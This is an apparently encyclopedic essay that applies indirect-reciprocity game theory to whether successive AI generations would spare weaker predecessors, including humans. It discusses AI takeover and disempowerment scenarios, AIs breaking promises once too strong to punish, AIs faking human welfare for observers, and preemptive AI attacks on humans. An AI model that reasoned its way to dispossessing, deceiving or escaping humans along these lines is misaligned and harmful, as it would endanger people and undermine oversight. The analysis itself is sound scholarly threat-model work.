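# Reputation and indirect reciprocity as reasons for successive AI generations to protect weaker predecessors

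## How reputation makes helping pay, and how a chain of AI generations differs

In indirect reciprocity, an agent helps another because third parties who learn of it will treat the helper better later, whereas in direct reciprocity the recipient returns the help. The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term and argued in 1987 that human moral systems rest on indirect reciprocity. Evolutionary game theorists have since worked out which forms of it last.

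Some writers on the future of AI apply indirect reciprocity to a chain of AI generations, each stronger than the last and able to remove or dispossess it, with humans as the first and weakest link. Every generation in this chain has a stronger successor to fear. If successors judge a generation by how it treated its predecessor, each generation has a reason to spare the one before it, and humans could hope for safety even from machines that care nothing for them. Other writers expect the strong to make agreements with each other and exclude the weak. The dispute is over whether successive generations of increasing strength can sustain such a norm, whether later generations would know who had kept it, and whether it would protect those who can never be strong.

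### The donation game and image scoring

In the donation game, one agent, the donor, can pay a cost c to give another agent, the recipient, a larger benefit b. Suppose c = 1 and b = 5. A donor who helps loses 1 and a donor who refuses loses nothing, so a self-interested donor refuses if the two will never meet again and nobody else will hear of it. But if two agents each take one turn as donor and one as recipient, each gains 4 if both help and nothing if both refuse.

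Reputation can make helping others benefit the helper. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) gave every agent a score that started at zero, rose by one when the agent helped and fell by one when it refused. Each agent helped only those whose score reached a threshold, which varied between agents. In one simulation of 100 agents, helping took a tenth as much from the helper as it gave the recipient, and agents left offspring in proportion to their net gains. After 166 generations, the only remaining strategy was to help anyone whose score was zero or higher. The average agent had only two or three encounters in its lifetime, almost never with the same partner twice.

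Observers use an assessment rule to decide whether an act gives the actor a good or bad reputation. Under image scoring, the rule used here, every refusal to help counts as bad, no matter who was refused.

How much do agents need to know about each other for this to work? A stripped-down version with two reputations gives the answer. An agent is good if it helped on its last turn as donor and bad if it refused. Nearly everyone is a discriminator, who helps the good, refuses the bad and gives strangers the benefit of the doubt. Let q be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation, and compare two agents over one turn as donor and one as recipient:

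- A discriminator pays c and later receives b, because every donor either knows it to be good or presumes so. Its total is b − c.
- A defector, who never helps, pays nothing. It receives b only from donors who have not heard about it, so its expected total is (1 − q)b.

A discriminator earns more than a defector when b − c > (1 − q)b, or q > c/b. With c = 1 and b = 5, a donor must know the recipient's record more than one time in five. At q = 0.5 the discriminator earns 4 and the defector 2.5; at q = 0.1 the discriminator still earns 4, but the defector earns 4.5. Nowak and Sigmund point out that this condition resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which natural selection favours helping a relative if the degree of kinship, rather than acquaintance, exceeds c/b.

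The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A defector starts with a clean record and receives help until its first refusal becomes known, so lives must be long enough for the bad reputation to harm it. The average number of rounds has to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). In the running example, that is 1.5 rounds when every record is known (q = 1) and nine rounds when q is 0.25. Discriminators must also be common enough at the start, because below a certain share of the population they lose to defectors.

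Cooperation also doesn't last once it is established. When Nowak and Sigmund let strategies mutate, discriminators beat the defectors, but unconditional helpers then spread among the discriminators, and their willingness to help anyone let the defectors return. Cooperation was also less common in larger populations. With about ten onlookers per act, cooperative strategies made up, on average over time, 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100.

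### Why some refusals have to count as right

An example with three agents shows a more basic flaw in image scoring. Ben has just refused to help someone who deserved help, so he counts as bad. Ada, who has always helped others, must now decide whether to help Ben. Cleo will later decide whether to help Ada.

If Ada refuses to help Ben, she avoids losing 1, but observers lower her reputation as they would any other refuser's. Cleo sees this and refuses to help Ada, who ends with 0. If Ada helps Ben, she loses 1, keeps her good reputation, receives 5 from Cleo and ends with 4. Ada therefore does better by helping Ben, a defector, even though the system depends on agents like her refusing him. Cleo then faces the same problem, because refusing Ada damages her own reputation too.

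Mistakes make this problem severe enough to end cooperation. Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, calculates their effect in a population made up entirely of conditional helpers. Suppose a share h of them has a good reputation and one intended donation in twenty fails by accident. Donors help only those with a good reputation, so after everyone has acted, the good share is 0.95h. It falls by about half in fourteen rounds and keeps falling toward zero. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, likewise found that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity when the model includes errors, while a rule based on standing can.

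The economist Robert Sugden introduced the idea of standing in 1986, in his analysis of a mutual aid game. An agent is in good standing if it has never wronged another agent in good standing, or has made amends. Refusing to help an agent in bad standing is therefore justified and doesn't harm the refuser's reputation. In the earlier example, Ada would now refuse Ben, keep her good standing and receive help from Cleo, ending with 5 instead of the 4 she would have had if she had helped him. Ben can become eligible for help again by giving up 1 to help the next agent he meets who is in good standing.

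The repair requires observers to have more information. Image scoring requires an observer to know only what the donor did, while standing also requires knowing who the recipient was and what that agent had done before. Sigmund notes that many participants in experiments seem content to judge the act alone, possibly because anything more is mentally taxing, and that eBay's ratings keep traders remarkably honest without taking account of who gives them.

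### What the successful norms share

A social norm, in this literature, is an assessment rule together with an action rule that tells donors whom to help. If observers look at the act, the donor's reputation and the recipient's reputation, there are eight cases to judge and so 256 possible assessment rules. With 16 action rules, that makes 4,096 combinations, most of them nonsensical. In papers of 2004 and 2006 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa went through them all. They found just eight assessment rules, now known as the leading eight, that keep cooperation high in spite of occasional errors and leave no opening for agents who act differently. The eight agree on the following:

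| Donor's standing | Recipient's standing | What the donor should do | Verdict if it helps | Verdict if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuse | Varies | Good |
| Bad | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Varies | Varies | Varies |

There are eight rules because they differ on three verdicts, each with two possible values. Under all of them, good agents help each other, and observers identify anyone who refuses to help a good agent. Good agents can refuse to help bad ones without harming their own reputation, and a bad agent can regain a good reputation by helping a good one.

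Two of the eight norms ignore the donor's own past, and most of the later literature uses these two. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, define them by how observers judge a donor who meets a bad recipient. Under Simple Standing, observers judge the donor good whether it helps or refuses, while under Stern Judging they judge it good only if it refuses. In the example, Ada would end up with 4 after helping Ben under Simple Standing, but with −1 under Stern Judging, because Cleo would then refuse to help her.

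The entry for justified refusal matters most here. Murase, Kim and Baek (2021), in *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, observe that a norm without it is in effect image scoring and cannot keep cooperation stable. To test whether the pattern depends on having only two labels, they added a third, "neutral", and searched some 33 billion norms by supercomputer. About two million were stable and cooperative across a wide range of benefits and costs. All of these let agents punish defectors and recover from mistakes, although in some the recovery was gradual and in some the punisher's own label changed.

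### Stability when observers make mistakes

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that errors are rare. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) drops that assumption and proves exactly which norms are stable for any given error rate. It keeps public assessment, in which all observers share one verdict on each agent, and allows three kinds of mistake. Observers reach the wrong verdict with probability μ, they mistake a refusal for help with probability ε, and an intended act of help fails with probability μₑ.

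Their proof runs through a single quantity, written Δv: how much more an agent can expect over its whole future if its reputation is good now than if it is bad. Take any of the four pairings in the table, and let G be the amount by which helping, compared with refusing, raises the donor's chance of a good verdict. The norm is stable if and only if

- G × Δv > c in every pairing where the norm prescribes help, and
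- G × Δv < c in every pairing where it prescribes refusal.

Helping has to buy enough reputation to cover its cost wherever the norm asks for help, and must fail to do so everywhere else.

For Simple Standing and Stern Judging, Δv comes to exactly b when intended help never fails, and it is easy to see why. A reputation lasts until the agent's next turn as donor, when a new verdict replaces it. Each round makes the agent donor or recipient with equal chance, so it can expect one turn as recipient before that happens, and in that turn a good name is worth b. The condition for both norms, with all three errors included, is then

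b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)].

If every error rate is 10%, the right-hand side is about 1.5, well below the running example's b/c of 5. If the share of wrong verdicts rises to 40%, the right-hand side exceeds 6 and the norm fails. At 50%, verdicts are no better than chance, and no benefit is large enough to sustain the norm.

Stern Judging, which had done best in earlier simulations, has the same error threshold as Simple Standing, but agents lose more by breaking it. The most error-tolerant of the eight norms is Staying, under which a donor's reputation doesn't change when it deals with a bad agent.

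The result has two limits that matter for its use outside biology. A population in which nobody helps is also stable, because reputation then changes nothing (Δv is zero) and no single agent gains by starting to help. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, extended the theory to groups and found the same problem under every norm they studied. The most robust cooperative norms in that study require a good agent to contribute when all its partners are good and to stop when exactly one is bad. For groups of two, these norms reduce to the leading eight. Under a few of them, good reputations never recover once the number of bad agents passes a tipping point. The theory therefore explains how cooperation can last among agents who already practise it, but explains much less about how it would begin.

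The other limit is that "stable" means only that a few agents who act differently will do worse as long as everyone keeps judging by the same rule. Sigmund warns that a rival way of judging could still take over. Glynatsi and colleagues themselves call public assessment a "strong idealization", and cooperation tends to collapse when each observer keeps a private view of everyone else.

### The chain and the sparing norm

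A chain here means a sequence of generations, starting with humans, in which each is stronger than the one before. The sparing norm is the rule that a stronger generation lets a weaker predecessor in good standing live and keep what it needs.

In the donation game, the stronger generation is roughly the donor and the weaker one the recipient. The cost c is whatever the stronger one gives up by holding back, such as land, energy, computing hardware, and perhaps some safety if the predecessor might still cause trouble. The benefit b is what the spared generation keeps. Suppose the first AI generation gives up 1 to leave humans with 5. It does this because it hopes to keep 5 of its own when the second AI generation arrives and looks at its record. If it had dispossessed humans instead, the second generation could dispossess it without losing standing, since that would be a justified refusal.

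The donation game differs from the AI case in one respect, because a player who refuses to help leaves the recipient no worse off, while a generation that declines to spare its predecessor takes something away from it, possibly permanently.

Beyond that, the chain breaks three assumptions that all the results above share.

**Roles are no longer drawn at random.** In the models, chance decides who is donor and who is recipient, and the finding that a good name is worth exactly b depends on even odds. In a chain, strength decides, so the third generation is always the potential donor to the second and the potential recipient of help from the fourth. This helps the argument for sparing predecessors in one respect. Nowak and Sigmund note that an agent with only two encounters in its life has a one in four chance of being donor first and recipient second, the only order in which anyone can punish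 it for refusing to help. Every AI generation in a chain has its encounters in this order, because it meets its predecessor before its successor.

**The weak never become donors to the strong.** In the standard model, any agent may later be any other agent's donor, so each has reason to care about every other agent's opinion. Once a generation in the chain has overtaken humans, they cannot refuse it anything it needs, even if they know it behaved badly.

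**Any reward must come from a third party stronger than the donor.** In the models, Cleo can be anyone who has heard about Ada. When the first AI generation decides what to do about humans, only a later generation can take Cleo's role. That generation would be strong enough to destroy the first and may not have been built yet.

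## The case that each generation has reason to protect the one before

People made this argument long before AI existed. In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers against Melos, a small island that had refused to join its empire. According to the historian Thucydides, the Athenian envoys refused to discuss justice because they thought it mattered only between equals in power. So the Melians appealed to Athens's own interest. They argued that everyone in danger benefits from being able to appeal to fairness, and that Athens needed this protection as much as anyone because its enemies would take terrible revenge if it ever fell.

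The envoys were unmoved. They expected a rival power such as Sparta to treat a beaten Athens less harshly than Athens's own rebellious subjects would. They also thought that leaving Melos independent would make Athens look weak to those subjects. After a siege, the Melians surrendered. The Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children into slavery and sent 500 colonists to take over the island.

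Eleven years later Athens lost its fleet. Xenophon writes in *Hellenica*, his history of the period, that nobody in Athens slept on the night the news arrived, because they expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and other small peoples. The Spartan commander Lysander gave Melos back to its surviving inhabitants and then blockaded Athens. When the starving city asked for terms, Corinth, Thebes and others wanted to destroy it. The Spartans refused to enslave a city that had done Greece great service during the Persian wars. Under the terms Xenophon records, Athens pulled down its long walls, gave up all but twelve ships, took back its exiles and agreed to follow Sparta in war.

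The Athenians came to fear what the Melians had described, and Athens's record played a part in the decision about its fate. But the Athenian envoys had been right about Sparta, and the Spartans cited Athens's service to Greece as a whole, not its treatment of weak islands. Sparta also gained an obedient ally, so its stated reason may not have been the decisive one. A single case can show that victors sometimes weigh a defeated rival's past, but not how often they do or whether the prospect restrains anyone beforehand, and it did not restrain Athens at Melos.

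### The argument step by step

The version about machines is several decades old. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) credits the statistician I. J. Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule": treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. Vinge remembered hearing about the rule in the 1960s but could not find where Good had written it. He liked the idea, but most of his friends did not believe it because its game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate. Indirect reciprocity is one attempt to explain that payoff.

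The argument starts from the expectation that every generation will meet a stronger one. In a 1965 passage that Vinge quotes, Good reasoned that a machine far surpassing humans at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. Vinge expected each round to take less time than the one before. A generation only has to think a stronger successor is likely enough to prepare for, even if it isn't certain. However, a generation able to stop anyone from building a stronger successor would not have this reason for restraint toward its predecessor.

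A successor has a self-interested reason to care how its predecessor behaved if it expects to be judged too. Suppose the second AI generation knows that a third will look at its record. It would lose its good standing by dispossessing a first generation that had spared humans, but not by dispossessing one that hadn't. The second generation therefore does best by treating the first as the first treated humans, even if it doesn't care about humans at all.

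An AI's record is also evidence of its character. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) opens with a thought experiment in which far superior aliens, who have intercepted all of humanity's broadcasts and scanned its internet, are due to reach Earth in 2040. Humans might wonder how visitors who had watched their wars would treat them, and would hope that the visitors came from a culture that helps others develop rather than one shaped by conflict. A successor deciding whether it can safely leave an older generation in place has a similar interest in that generation's past. If an AI destroyed its creators as soon as it could, its successor has a reason to expect it to attack others when it gets the chance. This argument doesn't depend on a shared norm, but it is weaker if the successor is so strong that its predecessor's character poses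 no danger to it.

What a generation gives up by sparing its predecessor must also be small compared with what it gains by being spared itself. A very advanced AI could give up very little. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so a civilisation gathering solar energy throughout the solar system would lose almost nothing by letting humans keep their daylight. An AI still confined to Earth would give up much more, because it needs the same resources as humans, who might also build another AI to oppose it. The first AI generation is therefore likely to give up the most through restraint, and it is the generation whose restraint humans need first.

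These considerations fit into one inequality. Let s be the chance that a stronger successor arrives while the present generation still has something to lose. Let d be the amount by which a record of sparing raises the chance that the successor spares it. Sparing costs c now and brings an expected s × d × b later, so it pays when

s × d × b > c.

In the running example, with c = 1 and b = 5, the product s × d must exceed 0.2. Suppose a successor is 80% likely to arrive, and a good record raises the chance of being spared from 30% to 80%. Then s × d is 0.4, and the generation gives up 1 for an expected gain of 2. If a good record raises the chance only from 30% to 40%, the expected gain is 0.4, and the generation does better by dispossessing its predecessor.

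Sparing a predecessor can be worthwhile even when the reward is very doubtful, if the sacrifice is small. If it means giving up 0.01 instead of 1, s × d need only exceed 0.002, and even a remote prospect of judgment would justify it. But if d is zero, as it would be if successors ignored records or spared nobody, the argument can't justify any sacrifice. It therefore depends above all on whether a good record changes what the successor does.

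### Law and the fear of being next

Strong agents may also restrain themselves because they fear each other. In *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, the economist Robin Hanson uses this fear to explain why future robots might leave humans alone. He first made the point in a 1994 essay about uploads, human minds copied into computers. Short people could band together and kill all the tall people. They don't, partly because blond people might be next, and nobody knows where the killing would stop.

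Hanson's explanation starts with the difficulty of organising such an attack. The victims must own enough to make it worthwhile, which gives small, poor groups some protection. Once a coalition has succeeded, the next attack is easier to organise, and every member has more reason to fear becoming its target. Attacks on well-integrated groups are even harder to organise. These groups hear about the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it and suggest other targets, and their friends and trading partners suffer if they disappear.

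A small example shows how strong this fear could be. Suppose there are ten equally powerful groups, each with property worth 10 to whoever takes it, and each values its own survival, property included, at 100. If nine groups destroy the tenth and share its property, each gains about 1.1. But suppose this makes a second attack possible, with each of the nine equally likely to be the victim. The survivors would gain a little more from that attack, but if its chance is above about one in nine, each group's risk of being destroyed outweighs its total expected gain. This reasoning doesn't apply to a group that is sure it would never be the victim, and the calculation also changes if the attackers can agree to stop after one victim. Whether they could agree to attack only humans is a separate question.

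Hanson sees no more reason for robots to exterminate humans than for people now to exterminate retirees, provided that robots stay well integrated into society, gain power gradually and peacefully, and at each step respect the law that keeps the peace among both humans and robots. The 1994 essay used the same reasoning to argue that it might be unwise to banish uploads to space, tax them especially heavily or treat them as property, because neighbouring nations, ethnic minorities and segregated classes fight or rebel more often than groups that live mixed together.

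In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson turns this into a proposal about generations. Older generations would save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve certain loyalties, under retirement and bequest contracts that courts enforce strictly. If people use and enforce such contracts everywhere, descendants who broke them would risk undermining the system of contracts their own society depends on. The philosopher David Chalmers had described an ideal in which AI systems provably keep benign values and pass them on to every system they create. Hanson considers contracts easier and safer, and notes that they have many successful precedents. Those precedents come from human societies, though, where each older generation had raised the younger one and still held some power over it.

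In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) describes a case with more than two generations. The first robots to replace human workers are emulations, computer models of particular human brains that typically run about a thousand times faster than the originals. They work in a few dense cities, while humans control most of the rest of the planet and live off investments in the emulations' economy. The emulations could easily buy the remaining land but don't care enough to do so. After a subjective century or two of work, an emulation's mind loses its flexibility, and it retires to a slower life. Retired emulations face much the same dangers as humans and become their allies in keeping the society stable. Each generation therefore has a stake in how the working population treats those who can no longer compete. Hanson still sees a serious danger in war or revolution, since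 the emulations could live through a few thousand years of history in a few calendar years.

At least one early sceptic of Hanson's view of law now partly accepts it. The sceptic had expected law to protect humans only while AI remained about as weak as they are. A simple calculation seems to support that expectation. A strong AI gains by taking a person's property whenever the property is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the person would have produced with it. Once machines can replace people cheaply, the property will usually be worth more. But the calculation covers only one AI and one human, and it may not apply to a large society.

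In a large society, law is in effect a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is attacked. Breaking that promise is risky for reasons that don't depend on human nature. Conspirators must recruit a majority before anyone reports them, and each person they approach can avoid punishment by refusing or exposing them. The chance that someone notices grows with each recruit. Even if the conspirators succeed, they belong to a smaller group with a precedent for robbing its weaker members.

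Sympathy and conformity may also hold human societies together, and AI systems may lack both. The safety of retirees is therefore weak evidence for the power of law, because people who felt sympathy for them would leave them alone anyway. Groups that most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals or hated minorities, are a better test. They often suffer terribly, but perhaps less than they would without any law. This is an impression without systematic data behind it, so it is unclear how much protection would remain among machines that felt nothing for humans.

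By this reasoning, the danger to humans also depends on how power is divided among AIs. Millions of powerful AIs may find it hard to conspire, even if humans are helpless against any one of them. Three AIs with as much power as everyone else combined would find it much easier, and a single AI stronger than the rest of the world would not need to conspire at all. Humans would therefore be safest among many AIs of different kinds, with trade and friendship across groups and the same laws for everyone. Separate laws for humans and machines would give a majority an existing division to exploit.

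Peer enforcement relies on groups within the same AI generation, rather than on judgment by a generation that has yet to be built. If that generation dispossesses humans, each group has reason to fear that the others could later do the same to it. This protection requires several groups that can threaten one another, so it could fail if the entire generation acted as one agent.

An AI might also gain more by leaving humans alive and productive than by taking everything they own. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants resources that humans own. If humans can punish theft and are better off doing so than letting it pass, the AI prefers to trade. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, humans can move away from the AI that takes the most, which limits what each one takes. An AI with no rivals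 still leaves humans part of what they produce if it is patient, because taking everything would reduce what it can take later. Even an AI with no lasting stake in humanity may have to pay in advance for goods that people have not yet made, because it can't steal them.

The worst outcome requires that humans have no credible sanctions and no way to leave, and that the AI be short-sighted. But the AI's incentive in Thompson's model comes from what humans produce. Reputation could in principle protect even a predecessor that produces nothing, because the protector's benefit comes from whoever is judging its conduct.

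### Judges from outside the chain

The strongest AI on Earth may expect no stronger successor, but it can't rule out powerful strangers, such as alien civilisations, AIs built by them, or the operators of a simulation it unknowingly lives in. Some writers argue that this uncertainty gives even an AI that doesn't care about humans a reason to keep them alive, a policy known as "preserve progenitors".

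One reason to expect strangers comes from the "grabby aliens" model, which Hanson and colleagues proposed to explain why humans have seen no aliens. In this model, some civilisations expand quickly through space, but they are so rare and so young that light from their expansion has not yet reached Earth. If humanity has appeared early in cosmic history, an AI from Earth might meet such civilisations after hundreds of millions of years. The argument works even if they don't exist, as long as the AI thinks they might and keeping humans alive takes few enough resources to be a worthwhile precaution.

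A record of sparing its creators could help an AI convince strangers that it can live beside weaker agents and plan for the long term. Destroying humanity is also irreversible, so an AI unsure what future observers will value has reason to wait. Surviving humans might also prove useful in ways it can't yet foresee.

How much weight this carries depends on the AI's decision theory, its rule for choosing between actions.

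- Causal decision theory recommends the action that causes the best expected results. An AI that follows it spares humans only if doing so could bring about something it wants, such as better treatment by an observer who learns of it. Ordinary indirect reciprocity works in this way.
- Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Sparing humans might be good news, because restrained agents may tend to survive contact with others. But if ruthless agents tend to survive, destroying humans would be the better news, so this theory could favour either choice.
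- Functional and updateless decision theories recommend choosing as if the decision also settled what every agent with the same decision procedure will do. An AI that prefers a universe of restrained neighbours then has a reason to show restraint itself, even if nobody ever sees it.

The functional theory supports sparing more directly in a chain than among strangers, because an alien AI that spares its own creators has not promised anything to an AI from Earth. In a chain, the first AI generation decides what to do about humans, and the second later makes the same kind of decision about the first. If both reason in the same way, a policy of sparing gives the first generation −1 + 5 = 4 in the running example, while a policy of dispossessing gives it nothing. The first generation gets 4 even if the second never learns what happened to humans. But generations that differ greatly in strength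 and design may not reason alike, and the causal theory does not treat the resemblance as a reason to spare.

An AI that preserves humans with little sacrifice still complies with a shared norm, but it gives strangers only weak evidence of its character, just as a small gift from a billionaire is weak evidence of generosity. The AI could send a stronger signal by treating humans far better than bare preservation requires, but that would take more resources. Observers might also doubt the evidence, since faking human welfare could take fewer resources than providing it.

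Advanced AIs might not need records if they could inspect each other's minds. An AI from Earth could then discover that a stranger does not care how AIs treat their creators, which would weaken its reason for keeping humans. The reply is that opening a mind to inspection exposes its weaknesses, and that a more capable stranger might disguise its own mind. A long record of leaving humans alive lets the AI demonstrate restraint without exposing itself in this way. A different difficulty is that simulators might be selecting for ruthlessness. The argument assumes that an AI unsure of what simulators want would avoid an act it could not undo.

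An AI that preserves humans for these reasons may still not preserve much of what they value. It might keep a small population at subsistence level, without political power or any prospect of leaving Earth, and still be able to show that its creators are alive. A strict sparing norm would require more, because the AI would also have to let its predecessor keep what it needs. How much more would depend on what the judges count as need, and humans would have little say in that.

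## The case that the strong will cooperate among themselves and leave the weak out

If a stronger generation decided how much humans needed, humans would keep their possessions only with its permission. The philosopher David Hume described a relationship like this in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined people living among rational creatures so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, or make anyone "feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought common humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them no justice and the creatures would have no right to property.

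Hume's reason was that rules of justice exist because they are useful. After a shipwreck, survivors may grab whatever keeps them alive, no matter who owned it, because respecting property no longer serves its purpose. Property rules would be just as useless to people who could take everything from the creatures and never suffer for it.

Hume put animals in this position. He wrote that Europeans had been tempted to think of Native Americans the same way, and had then abandoned humanity as well as justice. He thought women had done better. Men in many countries had used their combined strength to deny women property, but women could usually "break the confederacy" through charm and persuasion. This was too optimistic in 1751, when English law gave husbands control of most of their wives' property. Still, it suggests the weak can gain rights by dividing the strong, and humans might try this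 if several AIs were competing.

In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, Sugden (2019) argues that Hume took duties of humanity, which call for gentle treatment of the weak, as seriously as duties of justice. Duties of humanity come from natural sympathy, while duties of justice come from the usefulness of a rule. A machine without sympathy would therefore lack Hume's reason for treating the weak kindly as well as his reason for treating them justly.

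In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from rules that rational, self-interested agents would accept for mutual benefit. He conceded that animals, the unborn and people with disabilities from birth fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* lists the global poor among the groups such theories may leave out.

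Eggers (2017), in *Applied ethics*, attributes the exclusion of the weak to their lack of power. Agents accept limits on their freedom only in return for something, so they include a being in the agreement only if it could do harm they want to prevent or provide a benefit they couldn't easily get otherwise. Eggers adds that this excludes the weak only if the strong are narrowly selfish. If some of the strong care about children or animals, they can make protection a condition of their own cooperation, and the others may accept. Peter Vanderschraaf also describes a version of the theory that permits protection of the vulnerable without requiring it. A single powerful AI that cared about humans might be enough to protect them, if the other AIs needed its cooperation.

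### What happens when the strong simply take

In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) worked out who gets what when strength alone decides. They rank agents by strength, and everyone knows the ranking. A stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one and loses nothing by doing so. A division of goods is stable if no agent wants something that a weaker agent holds or that nobody has claimed.

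Suppose that two AI generations and humans share three sites, and each can use only one. The sites have these values to them:

| Site | Second AI generation | First AI generation | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Reservoir | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Desert | 2 | 10 | 1 |

We can find the stable division by letting the agents choose in order of strength. The second AI generation takes the farmland and the first takes the desert. Humans get the reservoir, which is worth 2 to them. They would prefer the farmland but can't take it.

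If the second AI generation swapped sites with humans, it would lose 1 and they would gain 5, the same numbers as in the donation game, but nothing in the jungle rewards it for swapping. The division is still efficient in the economists' sense, because no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that jungle outcomes are efficient under standard assumptions, as competitive market outcomes are. Rubinstein intended the comparison partly as a comment on economists' praise of markets, since an efficient outcome can still be terrible for the weak.

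Humans get a site only because each agent can use just one. If the second AI generation could use two, it would also take the reservoir and leave humans with nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without some limit on consumption, the strongest agent would take everything. An AI that could always find a use for more energy or hardware might have no such limit.

The jungle model is a baseline rather than a forecast. It covers a single moment, so no agent in it has a past record or a stronger successor to fear. It also leaves out coalitions, and Hanson's argument about the fear of being next depends on them.

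Trade can change the result too. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, Houba and Luttens (2025) let the stronger of two agents use force first and trade afterwards. They find that trade rarely starts from the pure jungle division, because the stronger agent uses force as a threat to get better terms. In the example, humans would pay up to 5 for the farmland and the second AI generation would accept anything above 1. Both could gain, but only if humans had something the second generation wanted and could not seize.

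In the jungle, everyone is also assumed to know who is strongest. Salib and Goldstein (2026) model a conflict in which neither side has yet disempowered the other. They argue that present law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. An AI might therefore attack humans while they were still strong enough to threaten it. To reduce this danger, they propose giving AIs some of the rights that corporations have, such as the rights to make contracts and hold property.

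### Promises that nobody can enforce

Legal rights protect the weaker side only while the stronger side has to respect the law. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. The mice also make the major decisions by running across a board marked with options, and humans must obey. Nobody could predict when or how this arrangement would end, but humans would almost certainly end up with the real power.

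In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether humans could instead make a deal with an AI that they can still shut down. Humans would let it grow into a superintelligence, and in return it would later devote a significant share of the universe's resources to a future they wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against the deal.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI to value promises for their own sake. People who keep their word gain a reputation that brings them more deals, but natural selection could not easily produce people who kept only the promises that benefited them. It produced a general dislike of cheating instead, so people sometimes keep promises even when they could get away with breaking them. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI training would produce the same dislike. An AI could get the benefits of honesty by working out,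 case by case, when honesty was useful.

Once the AI was too strong to punish, it would have no practical reason to keep its word. If two players know they will meet exactly ten times, neither can retaliate after the tenth round, so a selfish player cheats in that round. In ordinary life people rarely know which meeting will be their last, which helps keep them honest. But sometimes one side becomes so strong that it knows the other can no longer retaliate.

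Yudkowsky and Soares cite the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist. The Europeans still had to deal with other countries, but any damage they expected to their reputation did not stop them. The example therefore counts against relying on indirect reciprocity as well as against trusting the stronger side's promise. However, some Europeans largely kept their treaties, and many rulers have rewarded foreign supporters generously.

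Even if an AI sincerely wanted to bind itself, humans couldn't tell whether the commitment would survive its growth into a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to someone buying a used car for $8,000, when a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. A buyer who can't tell the difference should pay only if more than four in five of the cars on offer work. But a dealer who notices the buyer's ignorance has an incentive to bring out a broken one, even though the same dealer might be honest with a mechanic.

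### How AIs could trust each other without reputations

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might be able to judge each other by inspecting one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that other AIs could see they were trustworthy. Two AIs could also supervise the construction of a third that both trusted to represent them.

In 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wrote programs that could read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma, and showed how this inspection could secure cooperation. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares describe, two prisoners each serve two years if both stay silent and three if both inform. If only one informs, the informer serves one year and the other serves four.

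A program called FairBot stays silent only if it can prove that the other program will. Two FairBots therefore both stay silent, even if their code differs, and each serves two years instead of three. Another program, PrudentBot, also stays silent with programs like FairBot but informs on certain "suckers". If the sucker stays silent, PrudentBot serves one year and the sucker serves four.

These programs don't need a record of past behaviour or the prospect of meeting again to cooperate. Humans can't use the same method, because they can't read an AI's mind well enough to make their cooperation depend on what it would really do. The AI therefore gains nothing by being one that would cooperate in return.

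If a successor could read its predecessor's mind, the predecessor's past behavior would also be less useful as evidence of its character, so a good record would do less to raise its chance of survival. A good record might still help, because successors could punish a predecessor for dispossessing humans, whatever they found in its mind.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would regard taking from humans as an offence. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from his own hens doesn't think he is a thief. Similarly, AIs could scrupulously respect each other's property while taking everything from humans.

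Philosophers have debated a similar point about animals. Eggers examines Shane Courtland's claim that strong individuals who harm the weak will lose the cooperation of other strong individuals. Courtland cites a statistical link between violence toward animals and violence toward people. He also points out that nobody would let someone they had seen tormenting a cat look after their children.

Eggers replies that people might still cooperate with the cat's tormentor in less personal matters. More fundamentally, the evidence comes from societies that already teach people to protect the weak, where cruelty shows a willingness to break shared rules. Among agents who had never had a rule against harming the weak, cruelty might be no guide to how they treat their equals. A successor would then have less reason to distrust an AI for harming humans, unless AIs already had a norm of sparing humans.

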